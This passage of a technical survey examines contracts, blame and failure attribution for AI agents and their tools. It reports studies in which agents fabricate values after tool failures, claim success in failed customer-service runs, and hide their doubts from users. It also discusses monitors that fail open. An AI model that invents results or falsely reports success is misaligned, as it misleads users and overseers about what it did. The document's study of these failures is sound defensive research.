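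The filter also helped agents complete tasks. Across four models and 102 tasks, agents succeeded 98.0% of the time with learned contracts, 99.0% with handwritten ones, and 77.5% when they saw all 100 tools. However, the tools only simulated their actions, and nearly all the recorded runs were successful, so they don't show some of the ways real tools fail.

These contracts are too simple for assigning blame. They can require an order number, but they can't express that the amount must be at most the remainder. Learning from recorded runs also has the same problem as copying the code. If every recorded refund was a hundred times too small, the learned contract would treat that as normal. Babu and Iyer recommend that people review the contracts of high-risk tools, and that review should include asking what the tool is supposed to do.

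### Missing contracts inside the agent

Weng and colleagues studied the places where agent programs call a model. To avoid copying the code's mistakes into the contracts, they had one AI agent describe the purpose of each call without mentioning the existing checks. A second agent used only that description to write the contract the program should have. A third extracted the checks already in the code, and a fourth compared them with the contract. Human reviewers made 17,428 judgments on these steps and agreed closely, although chance-corrected agreement was low on a few questions where nearly every answer was the same.

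They sorted the existing rules by how strongly the program enforces them. For the refund agent, the three levels might look like this:

| Level | Example | What it takes to break the rule | Share of 5,017 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | The prompt tells the model never to refund more than the remainder | A model error or a hostile instruction | 21.9% |
| Code-checked | The harness rejects amounts above the remainder | A bug in the check | 70.5% |
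| Capability-bound | The harness removes the refund tool once nothing remains | Nothing, because the model cannot make the call | 7.6% |

Although 82% of the calls had code checks both before and after them, the programs failed to fully meet 63% of the 2,699 rules they should have had, including 72% of the rules about the model's reply. The usual problem was a check that covered only some cases. Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, has an optional safety check that uses a model to decide whether to allow a tool call. If the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails, Gemini CLI allows the call.

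Other analysts might have required somewhat different rules. Weng and colleagues excluded 83% of the gaps as not being security problems, for example because another check caught the bad value or nothing acted on it. They traced the more serious gaps to 60 weaknesses and triggered 38 of them in tests. Small code changes stopped the original attack in all 38 cases and left no known way around the fix in 23.

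Prompt-only rules also make blame harder to assign, because when the model breaks one, no check fails and the log contains no verdict. In 268 cases, the rule covered only the reply's format, such as the maximum length of a list, and ordinary code could have checked it.

### Who is to blame when the contract is silent?

No contract covers everything, so an investigator needs a rule for assigning blame when a clause is missing. The rule could be to blame nobody, the party that could have written the clause, or whoever knew about the hazard. The choice of rule changes the verdict in three cases: the retry that paid twice, the tool that made a saved file executable, and a security gap in Khoj, a personal assistant that Weng and colleagues tested. Khoj's developers noted in the code's history that its option to fetch web pages directly must stay off except in single-user installations. Once an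 administrator turned it on, any user could make Khoj fetch pages from its server's internal network.

| Case | Nobody | Could have written the clause | Knew the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry pays twice | Nobody | Tool's provider | Anyone who had seen it happen before |
| Tool makes a file executable | Nobody | Tool's provider | The developer who wrote that line |
| Khoj fetches internal pages | Nobody | Khoj's developers | The developers, and the administrator if they read the warning |

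Blaming nobody lets both parties rely on what the contract contains, as in Meyer's rule against hidden clauses. A monitor can also apply this no-blame rule using only the contract and the trace. However, the rule favors parties that promise less. The 2,170 tools that Shi and colleagues found without descriptions would have no promises to break beyond those in their schemas.

Blaming the party that could have written the missing clause gives that party a reason to write it. This should usually be the provider when the clause concerns a tool's internal behaviour, because the provider can most easily find out what its own code does, and the deployer when it concerns the shop's own policies, such as a limit on refunds. The rule becomes unfair if it covers hazards that nobody could have foreseen, and it could lead providers to publish long lists of disclaimers.

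Under the protocol's defaults, a client should assume that a tool without annotations can make destructive changes and is unsafe to repeat. Salesforce's *General Best Practices* warns that leaving out the read-only annotation on a tool that only reads data causes unnecessary "are you sure?" prompts. The omission makes the provider's own tool less convenient, and the provider can fix it with one line.

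In the double refund, however, if the provider left out the annotation about repeats, the same default moves the fault to the agent, which should have assumed that a retry was unsafe. Blaming the party that could have written the clause would put the fault on the provider instead. A default that makes clients cautious can therefore protect a provider that documented nothing.

Blaming whoever knew about the hazard fits cases like Khoj, where the developers wrote down the danger but did not build in a restriction. It also prevents a provider from using a vague description to avoid blame for a known defect. But it could discourage developers from writing warnings, since a developer who never looked for the problem would escape blame. Assigning blame this way also requires evidence such as bug reports and code history, which a monitor doesn't have during the run.

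The best solution for common hazards, such as repeated payments and deleted files, is to agree on default clauses in advance so that the contract covers them. For any other problem the contract doesn't cover, the monitor should blame neither party and record that no clause applied. It should keep this record separate from findings that both parties met the contract, because only a missing clause gives the contract's author something to fix.

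## If a tool fails silently, is the agent at fault for not noticing?

Suppose the agent calls `issue_refund` for 20 when 50 is still refundable. The tool returns "refunded 20" but records nothing, and the agent tells the customer that the refund is complete. This is a silent failure, a tool result that looks successful even though it is wrong or the effect never happened. The tool broke its contract, because the call was valid. It is less clear whether the agent should have caught the problem before telling the customer.

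### Relying on the tool or answering for it

Meyer's argument against redundant checks suggests that the agent may rely on the tool. The argument is mostly about preconditions, but Meyer applies similar reasoning to results. Once developers trust a library enough to release it, they may not need to monitor its postconditions. Its preconditions are still worth monitoring, because the newer code that calls the library is more likely to contain bugs. On this view, an agent that rereads the ledger after every refund is repeating the tool's work.

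This argument depends on two conditions that agent tools often don't meet. First, a supplier that fails must report the failure. *ET*, a chapter of the Eiffel documentation, requires a failing routine to raise an exception in its caller, and calls returning "in a seemingly normal state" the worst way to handle the problem. Second, developers must trust the software. The same chapter treats turning off checks in a finished product as a trade-off between efficiency, the consequences of mistakes and the developers' confidence in the product. Developers have less reason for confidence in a tool that another company runs and can change suddenly.

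*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) takes the opposite view. It uses promise theory, which models a system as independent parties that announce what they intend to do. No party can make a promise on another's behalf, and whoever receives a service decides whether to accept it. Burgess calls this the Downstream Principle and concludes that if a tool returns a false result, the agent is responsible for rejecting it. The provider remains responsible for serious bugs and for making less than its best effort.

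The principle's weak point is its inference that an agent able to refuse a result is responsible for refusing it. An agent could reject a false "refunded 20" reply only by rejecting the true ones too, because they look the same. Burgess also gives the end user, here the customer, the final responsibility for using the whole chain, though the customer can usually see less of it than anyone else.

### Two contracts for one refund

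Much of this dispute goes away if the agent's promise to the customer has its own contract. Eiffel Software describes a call as contracting out part of a task, so the agent is the client in one contract and the supplier in another:

- The tool owes the agent the refund and an accurate reply, as in the original refund contract.
- The agent owes the customer either the refund, if shop policy allows it, or a truthful report that it did not go through.

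The missing refund breaks both contracts. Under Meyer's rule, the tool is at fault toward the agent. The agent is at fault toward the customer, who never dealt with the tool. So the shop can owe the customer an apology and still have a complaint against the tool's provider.

Eiffel Software allows three responses when a subcontractor fails: trying another way, reporting the failure to the client, or continuing if the alarm turns out to be false. An agent that doesn't know about the failure can't choose any of them. The verdict on such an agent depends on how strict its contract with the customer is. One version could require every report to be true, and a milder one could require the agent to claim only what it has checked:

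| What the agent does | Reports must be true | Claims must have been checked |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the tool's reply and reports "Your refund is complete" | Breach | Breach |
| Reads only the reply and reports "The refund system accepted this, but I have not confirmed it" | No breach | No breach |
| Reads a ledger copy that wrongly shows the refund and reports "Your refund is complete" | Breach | No breach |

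The strict version protects the customer, who has no reason to care which system failed, but the milder one better tests whether the agent was careless.

The chain can be longer. Suppose the refund tool passes each request to a payment provider. With a strict contract at each link, the verdicts depend on where the false statement first appears:

| What happens when the provider has booked nothing | Provider's contract with the tool | Tool's contract with the agent | Agent's contract with the customer |
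|---|---|---|---|
| The provider replies "refunded", and the tool and agent repeat it | Provider in breach | Tool in breach | Agent in breach |
| The provider replies "pending", the tool changes this to "refunded", and the agent repeats it | Met | Tool in breach | Agent in breach |
| The provider and the tool reply "pending", and the agent reports "refunded" | Met | Met | Agent in breach |

This assumes that the contracts allow "pending" as an answer. The customer has a claim against the agent in every row, so an investigator can't tell from that verdict alone where the false statement began and has to trace the breaches back toward the provider.

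### How often agents notice

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) directly measured whether agents notice tool faults. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, in 1,920 trials. In the faulty trials, one tool call went wrong once. Three of the four fault types produced an error message. In the fourth, the call succeeded but returned a wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. Another model, which was not told whether there was a fault, then read the call, the result and the agent's next words, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

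Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked correctly, so some of the 58.8% would have happened anyway. If agents report such problems at the same rate in faulty trials, the share of otherwise silent trials in which the wrong value prompted a report is

(58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) = 32.0 / 73.2 ≈ 44%

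The same calculation for error messages gives 88%. These estimates are for models well behind today's best, and an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counted as not noticing.

Some of the wrong values contained clues, such as a fuel level higher than the tank could hold. The reply about the missing refund contains no clue, because it is exactly what a working tool would return. The agent could catch the failure only by checking something other than the reply.

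In these experiments, a wrong value changed only the tool's reply, and the action still took effect. Agents left the simulated systems in the expected state in 60.4% of those trials, close to the 63.3% agreement between two runs without faults. The damage was therefore mostly in what agents told users, which the contract with the customer covers.

### What agents report after a failure

Two other studies looked at agents' final answers. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks that used real files, real databases and a local web server, and made the tools fail in nine ways. Every task could still be answered correctly by another route. Across 2,100 runs with tool failures, agents answered correctly in 45.6%, gave no answer or admitted failure in 37.1%, and stated something wrong or unsupported as fact in 17.3%. That last figure ranged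 from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Agents fabricated answers most often when they received incomplete data, doing so in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% when the system denied them permission. In one example, the agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750. Kaynar and colleagues then kept the failing call the same and varied only its reply. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs when the reply contained misleading partial data and in 16.0% when it was an explicit denial, so the content of the reply was responsible for much of the difference.

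In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts that only a fictional company's systems held, such as an account balance. They made every tool call return something unusable, so the model had no way to find the answer. They counted an answer as dishonest if it stated a value anyway or gave a false reason for refusing, such as a lack of access to balances. The rate of dishonest answers was 10.2% with a neutral prompt and 14.1% with one that told the model to base its answer on the tool's value. It was 24.7% with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, although that test replayed the tool calls instead of running them live.

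The three studies' percentages answer different questions:

| Study | What counted | Could the agent still get the right answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | The agent's next words treat the result as a problem | Yes, because later calls worked | 58.8% for wrong values |
| Kaynar and colleagues | The final answer is wrong or unsupported | Yes, by another route | 6–26%, depending on the model |
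| Sethi and colleagues | The answer invents a value or a reason for refusing | No | 10–25%, depending on the prompt |

Kraishan's 41% rate of missed wrong values is compatible with Kaynar and colleagues' overall rate of 17.3%, because an agent that misses a fault can still reach the right answer by another route. Kaynar and colleagues' rate is also lower because most of their faults produced visible errors.

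In Sethi and colleagues' tests, the rate of dishonest answers depended almost entirely on whether the tool's error was visible. With a prompt that produced a 14.1% dishonest rate overall, the rate was zero when the tool returned an error status and 45.3% when it returned a status of "ok" with the value blacked out. Adding what they describe as a single sentence, which made the model write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before its answer, cut the overall rate to 0.87%. Answers improved on 92 of 688 questions and got worse on one. Telling the model to verify the result, without requiring the status line, lowered the rate only to 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues think models need a named alternative to answering, which none of the prompts they examined from nine frameworks provided.

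This result may not carry over to harder cases. The added text also lists what counts as a failure, including six of the test's eight failure types. Every tool call in the test failed, so the study doesn't measure how often the model would wrongly mark a good result as failed. A balance of "#Zx!!" is also easier to recognise as a fault than a plausible wrong number. When Kraishan told two models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, the share of wrong values they noticed went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent values, and fabrication on incomplete data went from 38% to 40%. Prompts seem to help agents act on visible faults but do little about hidden ones.

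More reasoning does not reliably help either. In Kraishan's study, reasoning models reported problems 9.3 percentage points less often than otherwise similar models. But when Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. The results may differ because reasoning models catch some faults without mentioning them, which Kraishan's measure would miss.

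Agents sometimes doubt a tool's result without telling the user. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, rewrote web search results to contain plausible wrong answers. Across 14 models, agents repeated the wrong answer 68.0% of the time, and 56.4% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. All 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II after a false search result. Four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, still repeated about half of the wrong answers. In some runs, the agent questioned the result in its reasoning and even included the right answer there, but gave the user the wrong one without warning. The agent is most clearly at fault in these runs, because it already had evidence against its own report.

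Agents also often make false reports in benchmarks without deliberate faults. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed customer-service runs and found that agents claimed success in 616 of them. They did so in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but only 3% of failed telecom runs, where the simulated customer could verify the result. The telecom tasks may differ in other ways, so Advani treats independent verification as promising but unproven.

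### Failures spread over several layers

A tool that looks like one program to an agent is often several. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited 15 biology databases in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. Each database offers an API (an interface for other programs), which a wrapper turns into tools. The audit confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases. Of the 91 failures, 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper. Agents misinterpreted a usable result for only six of the 15 databases.

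- In the API: BiGG Models, a database of metabolic models, returns an empty organism field for one model, although its website displays the organism.
- In the wrapper: ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, identifies which submissions count toward a variant's overall classification, but the wrapper drops that field.
- In the agent: ChIP-Atlas gives a score defined as −10 × log10(Q), where a smaller Q means stronger statistical evidence. A score of 50 means Q = 0.00001, but the agent treated the score as a general confidence rating.

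Singh and colleagues built the test cases around suspected problems, so the share of failures, 91 out of 198, isn't an estimate of how often tools fail in ordinary use. Not every failure they counted is a breach. For example, ChIP-Atlas offers an analysis on its website that its API lacks, which breaks a contract only if someone promised that the API would include it.

An agent can't be expected to notice that a wrapper dropped a field it didn't know existed, but it can avoid overstating what the tool returned. Singh and colleagues give the example of an API that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as "the records". The agent could have accurately said that the tool returned 1,000 records.

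### How much checking is reasonable?

Checking every result would be slow and expensive, so the duty to check should depend on what a check is likely to prevent. A simple test is whether

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance of a silent failure, d is the chance that the check reveals it, L is the loss if nobody notices, and c is the cost of the check, including false alarms. Suppose one refund in 1,000 silently goes missing, each missing refund costs the shop 30, and reading the ledger reveals 90% of them. The check then prevents an average loss of 0.001 × 0.9 × 30 = 0.027 per refund, so it is worthwhile at a cost of 0.01. If the agent were looking up opening hours and a mistake cost only 1, the same check would prevent a loss of 0.0009 and wouldn't be worth making.

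The value of d depends on where the second reading comes from. In *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, a second attempt worked well when the fault happened once, but agents kept adopting wrong answers even after checking when the fault repeated. If the refund tool and the ledger lookup use the same faulty copy, d is close to zero, and the agent has little reason to make that check even for a large refund. It should tell the customer that it could not confirm the payment.

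A second model that reads the transcript is also a weak check. Advani tested five models as judges of whether a customer-service agent had finished its task. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, largely because they took a confident closing message as evidence of success.

Requiring evidence before an agent claims success works better. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents that produce computer-aided designs and made them measure a design before claiming it was done. Silent failures fell from 14 to 5 in 156 runs, compared with agents given the same feedback under a looser rule. The drop is borderline statistically significant, but the share of completion claims that were correct rose much more clearly, from 67.6% to 96.0%.

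The harness is usually the best place for the check because it doesn't rely on the model to detect the failure. After a refund, it can read the ledger and replace a false success message with an error. That would turn a silent failure into the kind that agents treated as a problem in 91.3% of Kraishan's trials. Sethi and colleagues suggest a similar conversion but have not tested it. Reporting the error would also satisfy Eiffel's rule that a caller must learn of a failure, so Meyer's division of labour would work again.

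This takes one extra lookup and no model call. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor in which a stronger model supervised the agent and code checked the agent's final answer. The step-by-step supervision alone averaged 6.4 model calls per run. The monitor cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% on incomplete data. If a tool returns only half the rows, a total computed from them is consistent with the tool's output, so comparing the two doesn't reveal that rows are missing.

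A reasonable duty would therefore require the agent to act on errors and contradictions it can see, and to confirm payments, bookings and deletions with an independent source before calling them complete. It should also attribute unchecked results to the tool. An agent that does all this and still passes on a false result has not been careless, although under the strict contract it owes the customer a correction.

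Tool providers can make silent failures easier for agents to notice. If the contract requires every reply to include the total number of matching records, an agent that receives 1,000 out of 10,000 can see that the list is incomplete, and is clearly at fault if it reports the list as complete.

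## Does blame point to the component that needs fixing?

Correct blame can still send a developer to the wrong component, because the blamed component may have passed on an error from another one. Programmers respond by writing stricter contracts around the blamed component, which often shifts the blame to another, and they repeat this until they reach the bug. Lazarek, King and colleagues tested this method in *Does Blame Shifting Work?* (2020) because papers on contracts had long claimed that blame helps with debugging but offered little evidence beyond anecdotes.

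### Following blame to a bug

The example program has three parts and lists prime numbers. `sift` takes a number and a stream of numbers, and should remove the multiples of that number from the stream. `sieve` keeps the first number in a stream, uses `sift` to remove its multiples from the rest, and then does the same with what remains. `primes` runs `sieve` on 2, 3, 4 and so on, and its contract requires every number in the result to be prime.

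The researchers planted a bug in `sift`, which now removes a number if division leaves a remainder of 1 instead of 0. When it divides by 2, it throws out 3 and keeps 4. A programmer could find the bug like this:

1. The program produces 2 and then 4. Because 4 is not prime, the monitor blames `primes`.
2. `primes` only passes on what `sieve` returns, so the programmer gives `sieve` a contract. Requiring whole numbers changes nothing, since 4 is a whole number. Requiring that no number be divisible by an earlier one moves the blame to `sieve`.
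3. The code of `sieve` is fine too, but it gets its numbers from `sift`. A contract that forbids `sift` to return multiples of its first argument moves the blame to `sift`.

The first two verdicts were correct under the contracts in force, although neither `primes` nor `sieve` needed fixing. An agent is in the same position as `primes` if it asks for a refund of 60 because a lookup tool reported a remainder of 60. A contract on the lookup tool would move the blame to the tool, and a contract on the database behind it might move the blame to the database.

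### How often the search succeeds

Lazarek and colleagues automated this search on seven programs written in Racket, each with 10 to 59 components. Every component had three possible contracts: an empty one, one that checked types, and the most precise one the researchers could write with Racket's standard tools. The smallest program had 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of contracts and the largest had about 10²⁸, so they took random samples.

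Each test program contained one small planted bug, such as a plus swapped for a minus or a reversed condition. Each search started from a combination of contract levels in which some contract failed. The software then made the blamed component's contract one level stricter and ran the program again, repeating this until it could go no further.

Across 228 buggy versions and 43,745 searches, blame ended on the faulty component in all but 276 cases, or 99.4% of the time. All 276 failures came from Dungeon, a program that draws maps for a game, and made up 7.4% of its searches. Lazarek and colleagues also measured whether each step brought blame closer to the bug, along the path that the bad value had taken. In three searches in another program, blame seemed to move away from the bug before reaching it, but they attribute this to how they measured distance.

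The success rate applies only to bugs that a contract can detect. The researchers generated 1,411 buggy versions but used only 228. They left out the others because some escaped even the most precise contracts, some ran out of time or memory, and testing all of them would have taken too long. Each program also had one bug in one place, whereas real faults often involve several.

### When one component uses up what another needs

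The failures in Dungeon all follow one pattern, which Lazarek and colleagues illustrate with a simplified program. Two functions take numbers from the shared sequence 1, 2, 3, 30 and pass them to a routine that accepts only numbers up to 10. The first function should take two numbers and the second should take one. A bug makes the first function take three. It gets 1, 2 and 3, which are all acceptable, so no check fails. The second function then gets 30, and the monitor blames it.

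Stricter contracts on the numbers can't move the blame to the first function, because every number it passed on was valid. Its mistake was taking too many, and Racket's standard contracts can't limit that. A programmer could write a contract that keeps a count, but the experiment didn't include one.

A monitor can also blame the wrong component when agents share a budget or quota. Suppose a delivery agent and a refund agent may together make 100 order lookups per hour, and the shop expects them to use 60 and 40 respectively. A bug in the delivery agent's harness repeats lookups, so the delivery agent makes 95. The refund agent's sixth lookup then exceeds the quota, and the monitor blames the refund agent.

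The monitor can blame the delivery agent only if it counts lookups across calls and the contract gives each agent its own share. The delivery agent would then breach the contract at its 61st lookup, before the refund agent had any trouble. If the shop never wrote the shares down, the delivery agent broke no obligation, and the contract's author needs to add a clause that sets them.

Monitoring can use up a shared resource. A monitor that reads the ledger before and after each refund makes two lookups, which may count toward the quota. Lazarek and colleagues ran into a subtler version of this problem. Checking whether a value belonged to a set made Racket assign the value an identifying number, which could change the order in which the program later processed its data.

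### Wrong code and wrong specifications

The 2020 experiment could not show how much of its success was due to blame, because ordinary error messages might have been enough to find the same bugs. *How to Evaluate Blame for Gradual Types* (Lazarek, Greenman and colleagues, 2021) compared blame with ordinary error messages. Gradual typing lets programmers combine modules that have type annotations with modules that don't. When a value passed between them doesn't match its expected type, either the untyped code has a bug or the types someone wrote for it are wrong.

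The study simulated a "rational programmer", an algorithm that does exactly what the error information suggests. When a program fails, the algorithm adds types to the untyped module that the error points to and reruns the program. The search succeeds when the compiler rejects a module's new types, because that exposes the disagreement.

The algorithm used blame from two kinds of checks. Strict checks wrap values as Findler and Felleisen's contracts do, while shallow checks look only at a value's outermost structure. Without blame, the algorithm relied on the stack trace, a list of the function calls in progress when the program failed. It also ran programs with no type checks, as TypeScript does, and used the language's own error messages.

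In the 2021 study, the bug was always in the untyped code. For *How to Evaluate Blame for Gradual Types, Part 2* (2023), Lazarek, Greenman and colleagues left the code alone and made the type specification wrong. The first study covered 72,192 test cases and the second 29,400. The searches succeeded at these rates:

| Information available | Bug in the untyped code | Wrong type specification |
|---|---|---|
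| Strict checks with blame | 85–90% | Nearly 90% |
| Shallow checks with blame | 85–90% | Nearly 70% |
| Strict checks without blame | Under 80% | About 45% |
| No type checks | Under 80% | Just under 65% |

When the code was wrong, blame from strict checks helped find the fault in about 11% of cases where the stack trace did not, measured over all such cases. The stack trace never succeeded where blame failed. Blame did not shorten successful searches. When the specification was wrong, adding blame to the same strict checks almost doubled the success rate.

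The difference comes from where a strict check fails. In one of the 2023 paper's examples, a type specification declares that a library returns a list of hash tables, but the library returns lists of pairs. The check fails as soon as the result reaches the client's code. The stack trace then lists only client modules, none of which is wrong, while the blame message names the library's interface. Once the algorithm adds types to the library, the compiler finds the conflict with the specification.

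Agent tools are prone to the same kind of mistake when their contracts come from inaccurate descriptions, so when a tool is blamed, someone should check its contract as well as its code.

The simulated programmer could open and edit the library, which a company using someone else's tool usually can't do. When Lazarek and colleagues counted only the searches that left the library untouched, strict checks with blame still did best, and searches based on stack traces never succeeded. A deployer who can't see inside a tool may therefore depend on blame even more than the simulated programmer did.

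The 2021 comparison probably understates the value of blame. It included only bugs that cause an error even without type checks, and early results from three programs tested without this restriction suggested that blame could help much more. *The Rational Programmer*, an overview of both studies, adds that Racket is unusually strict about bad inputs, so it detects many mistakes without type checks. JavaScript is more permissive. In the overview's example, a bank account accepts "pennies" as a deposit and then reports a balance of "100 pennies!". Agent tools that return a success message after doing nothing behave more like JavaScript, so contracts may help more with them than with Racket programs.

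No human programmers took part in any of these experiments. The results show that blame contains useful information, but people may not follow it as consistently as an algorithm does.

### Searching a run that may not repeat

Searching for the faulty component by making contracts stricter also requires running the program again, and the programs in the typing experiments behaved the same way each time. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that an agent can call different tools when it gets the same input twice. So a second run may not reproduce the failure.

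An investigator can instead apply the stricter contract to the recorded trace, if the trace contains the necessary data. Checking a new contract on the lookup tool, for example, requires the ledger's contents at the time of the lookup. If the monitor read the ledger only when the agent requested a refund, the investigator may be unable to tell whether the lookup was wrong.

Most research on failed agent runs uses failure attribution instead, in which a language model reads the trace and picks out the agent and the step that made the run fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard benchmark, Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. In most of these systems, several agents take turns working on a question.

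The correct answer for each run is its decisive error. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. For a mistake by agent i at step t in a run τ, let τ(i,t) be the same run with that mistake corrected. Everything before step t stays as it was, and later steps adjust to the correction. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest is the decisive error. Suppose one agent misreads a remainder of 50 as 60 and passes the wrong figure to a second agent, which then requests a refund of 60. Correcting either step would prevent the bad refund, so the decisive error is the first agent's misreading. But the refund tool's contract would blame the second agent, because that agent called the tool.

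Three experts produced the answers by reading the logs, which took about 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15–30% of their annotations and settled those by discussion. A method's accuracy is therefore how often it agrees with these experts, whereas the Racket researchers knew exactly where each bug was.

In 2025, the best methods found the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs and the decisive step in only 14.2%. On the longer runs, which came from a hand-crafted system, the best step accuracy was 8.77%. Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra found the step in 52.4% of the shorter runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3% of the runs from the hand-crafted system. The scores on the hand-crafted system are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that the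 test used only 28 of its runs. If so, a single run would change a score by 3.6 points.

Some models also seem to contain more information about the error than appears in their answers. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best prompt found the step with the error in 14.3% of the shorter runs. A simple classifier that Zheng and colleagues trained on the model's internal activity found it in 47.6%.

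### Broken rules as evidence

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives the judging model a list of broken rules. It generates the rules from the tools' schemas, any written policy and the run itself. Each rule has a test and a condition for when it applies. In one example, a shop's agent reported that 11 T-shirt options were available, and a rule's test counted the options in the tool's reply and got a different number. Code tests the rules where possible, and a language model tests the rest. The judge then reads the violations and the trace, and picks a step and one of nine causes.

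AgentRx looks for the first failure from which the run never recovers, which can differ from the error marked in Who&When. In one run, the Who&When experts marked an error that the system later got around by switching from its web-browsing agent to its file-reading agent. Barke and colleagues instead mark a later step, where the system made up a file path.

AgentRx improved step accuracy over earlier work by a relative average of 75%, which would raise an accuracy of 20% to 35%. In the benchmark that Barke and colleagues built for it, annotators marked 295 failures in 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, the hand-crafted system in Who&When. That is almost seven failures per run, and only one in each run was the critical one, so a list of violations isn't enough to identify it.

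The agent caused the critical failure by misinterpreting a tool's output in 52 of the benchmark's 170 runs, and by departing from its instructions or plan in 41. An invalid tool call, such as one with a missing argument, was the cause in only one run, so checking calls against input schemas would rarely have identified the critical failure. Contracts on what agents tell users and each other would cover more of these failures, but they are harder to write as code.

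### Auditing handoffs between agents

*BLADE* borrows directly from contract blame. It treats every point where an agent uses earlier information as a handoff with an unwritten contract. The agent should preserve the information's meaning, avoid treating a guess as a fact, and follow the task's requirements. A model called Jev, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers, makes the judgments in three stages:

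1. For each event in the run, Jev estimates which earlier events it depends on, repeats, contradicts or repairs.
2. For each event, BLADE selects up to two likely sources. Jev judges whether the event used each source properly, introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one.
3. Jev reads the whole run together with these findings and picks the decisive step. It can choose a step that has no finding against it.

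In one example, a program correctly calculates that Braintree and Honolulu are the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Quincy and Honolulu, and a later answer repeats the mistake. The audit is supposed to distinguish the misreading from the repetition, much as a contract at each handoff would.

BLADE's developers tested it on 1,228 failed runs. Some contained natural errors, and others came from Who&When Pro, a later benchmark in which researchers planted the errors. This table compares BLADE's step accuracy with that of the same model reading the whole run at once:

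| Group of runs | Errors | Whole run at once | BLADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-crafted | Natural | 24.1% | 31.0% |
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | Natural | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | Planted | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Who&When Pro, DyLAN | Planted | 52.6% | 56.6% |
| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT | Planted | 54.3% | 65.4% |
| Average of the five groups | | 52.0% | 57.6% |

The gains range from 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points. Tests on four of the groups removed parts of the method to find out where the gains came from. Using only the dependencies between events gave mixed results. Adding the audits raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points, and assigning the evidence to random pairs of events lowered it again. Auditing more handoffs didn't reliably help. BLADE audited only 13–23% as many handoffs as an exhaustive audit, and did as well or better on three of the four groups.

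The audit findings are much weaker evidence when errors occur naturally. In the Magentic-One runs with planted errors, 59.5% of the decisions that the audit marked as breaches were the decisive step. In the original Who&When runs, the figure was 11.9%, more than twice the 5.2% rate for decisions without a finding. Planted errors may be easier to recognise, because researchers insert them into runs that otherwise go well.

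### Can these benchmarks put a tool at fault?

A contract check compares a call with a clause that existed before the run, and anyone with the same contract and records can repeat it. AgentRx and BLADE apply rules that they infer after the run, which neither the agent's developer nor the tool's provider has agreed to. Both also let a model overrule detected violations. This approach is reasonable for debugging, where the aim is to find a likely place to look, but violating an inferred rule doesn't establish that anyone broke an obligation.

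Failure attribution starts with a failed run and looks for the mistake that caused the failure. A contract check can find a breach in a run that succeeded, or find none in a run that failed, as with the retry that paid twice.

The benchmarks make little or no allowance for a faulty tool. In Who&When, only an agent can make a decisive error. If the refund tool books 500 after a valid request for 50, no agent has made a mistake, so nothing meets the definition. An annotator who must name an agent anyway might choose the one that failed to check the ledger.

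AgentRx's "System Failure" category covers only connection problems, such as an unreachable service, and accounts for 8 of the 170 critical failures. AgentRx has no category for a tool that returns a wrong result. The nearest is "Misinterpretation of Tool Output", which would blame an agent for correctly reading a false reply. *BLADE* keeps only the audit findings that fault an agent's decision. Its last stage can select a tool's output as the decisive step, but its scores measure agreement with annotations that name an agent.

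Better scores on these benchmarks therefore don't show that a method can distinguish an agent's fault from a tool's. A suitable test would plant errors in agents, tools and contracts, and record where each one was. Much of the material for such a test already exists. Researchers have injected silent faults into tools to see whether agents notice them, and the 2023 typing study shows how to plant mistakes in a specification while leaving the code correct.

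## How does an audit get from a broken contract to the cause of the harm?

An audit usually starts with a loss and a log of several breaches, some of which may be unrelated to the loss. Astefanoaei, Gössler and colleagues write in *Apport des méthodes formelles pour l’exploitation de logs informatiques* that under French civil law, a victim seeking compensation must prove a fault, damage and a causal link between the two. A contract monitor can establish the fault, but proving the causal link requires further analysis.

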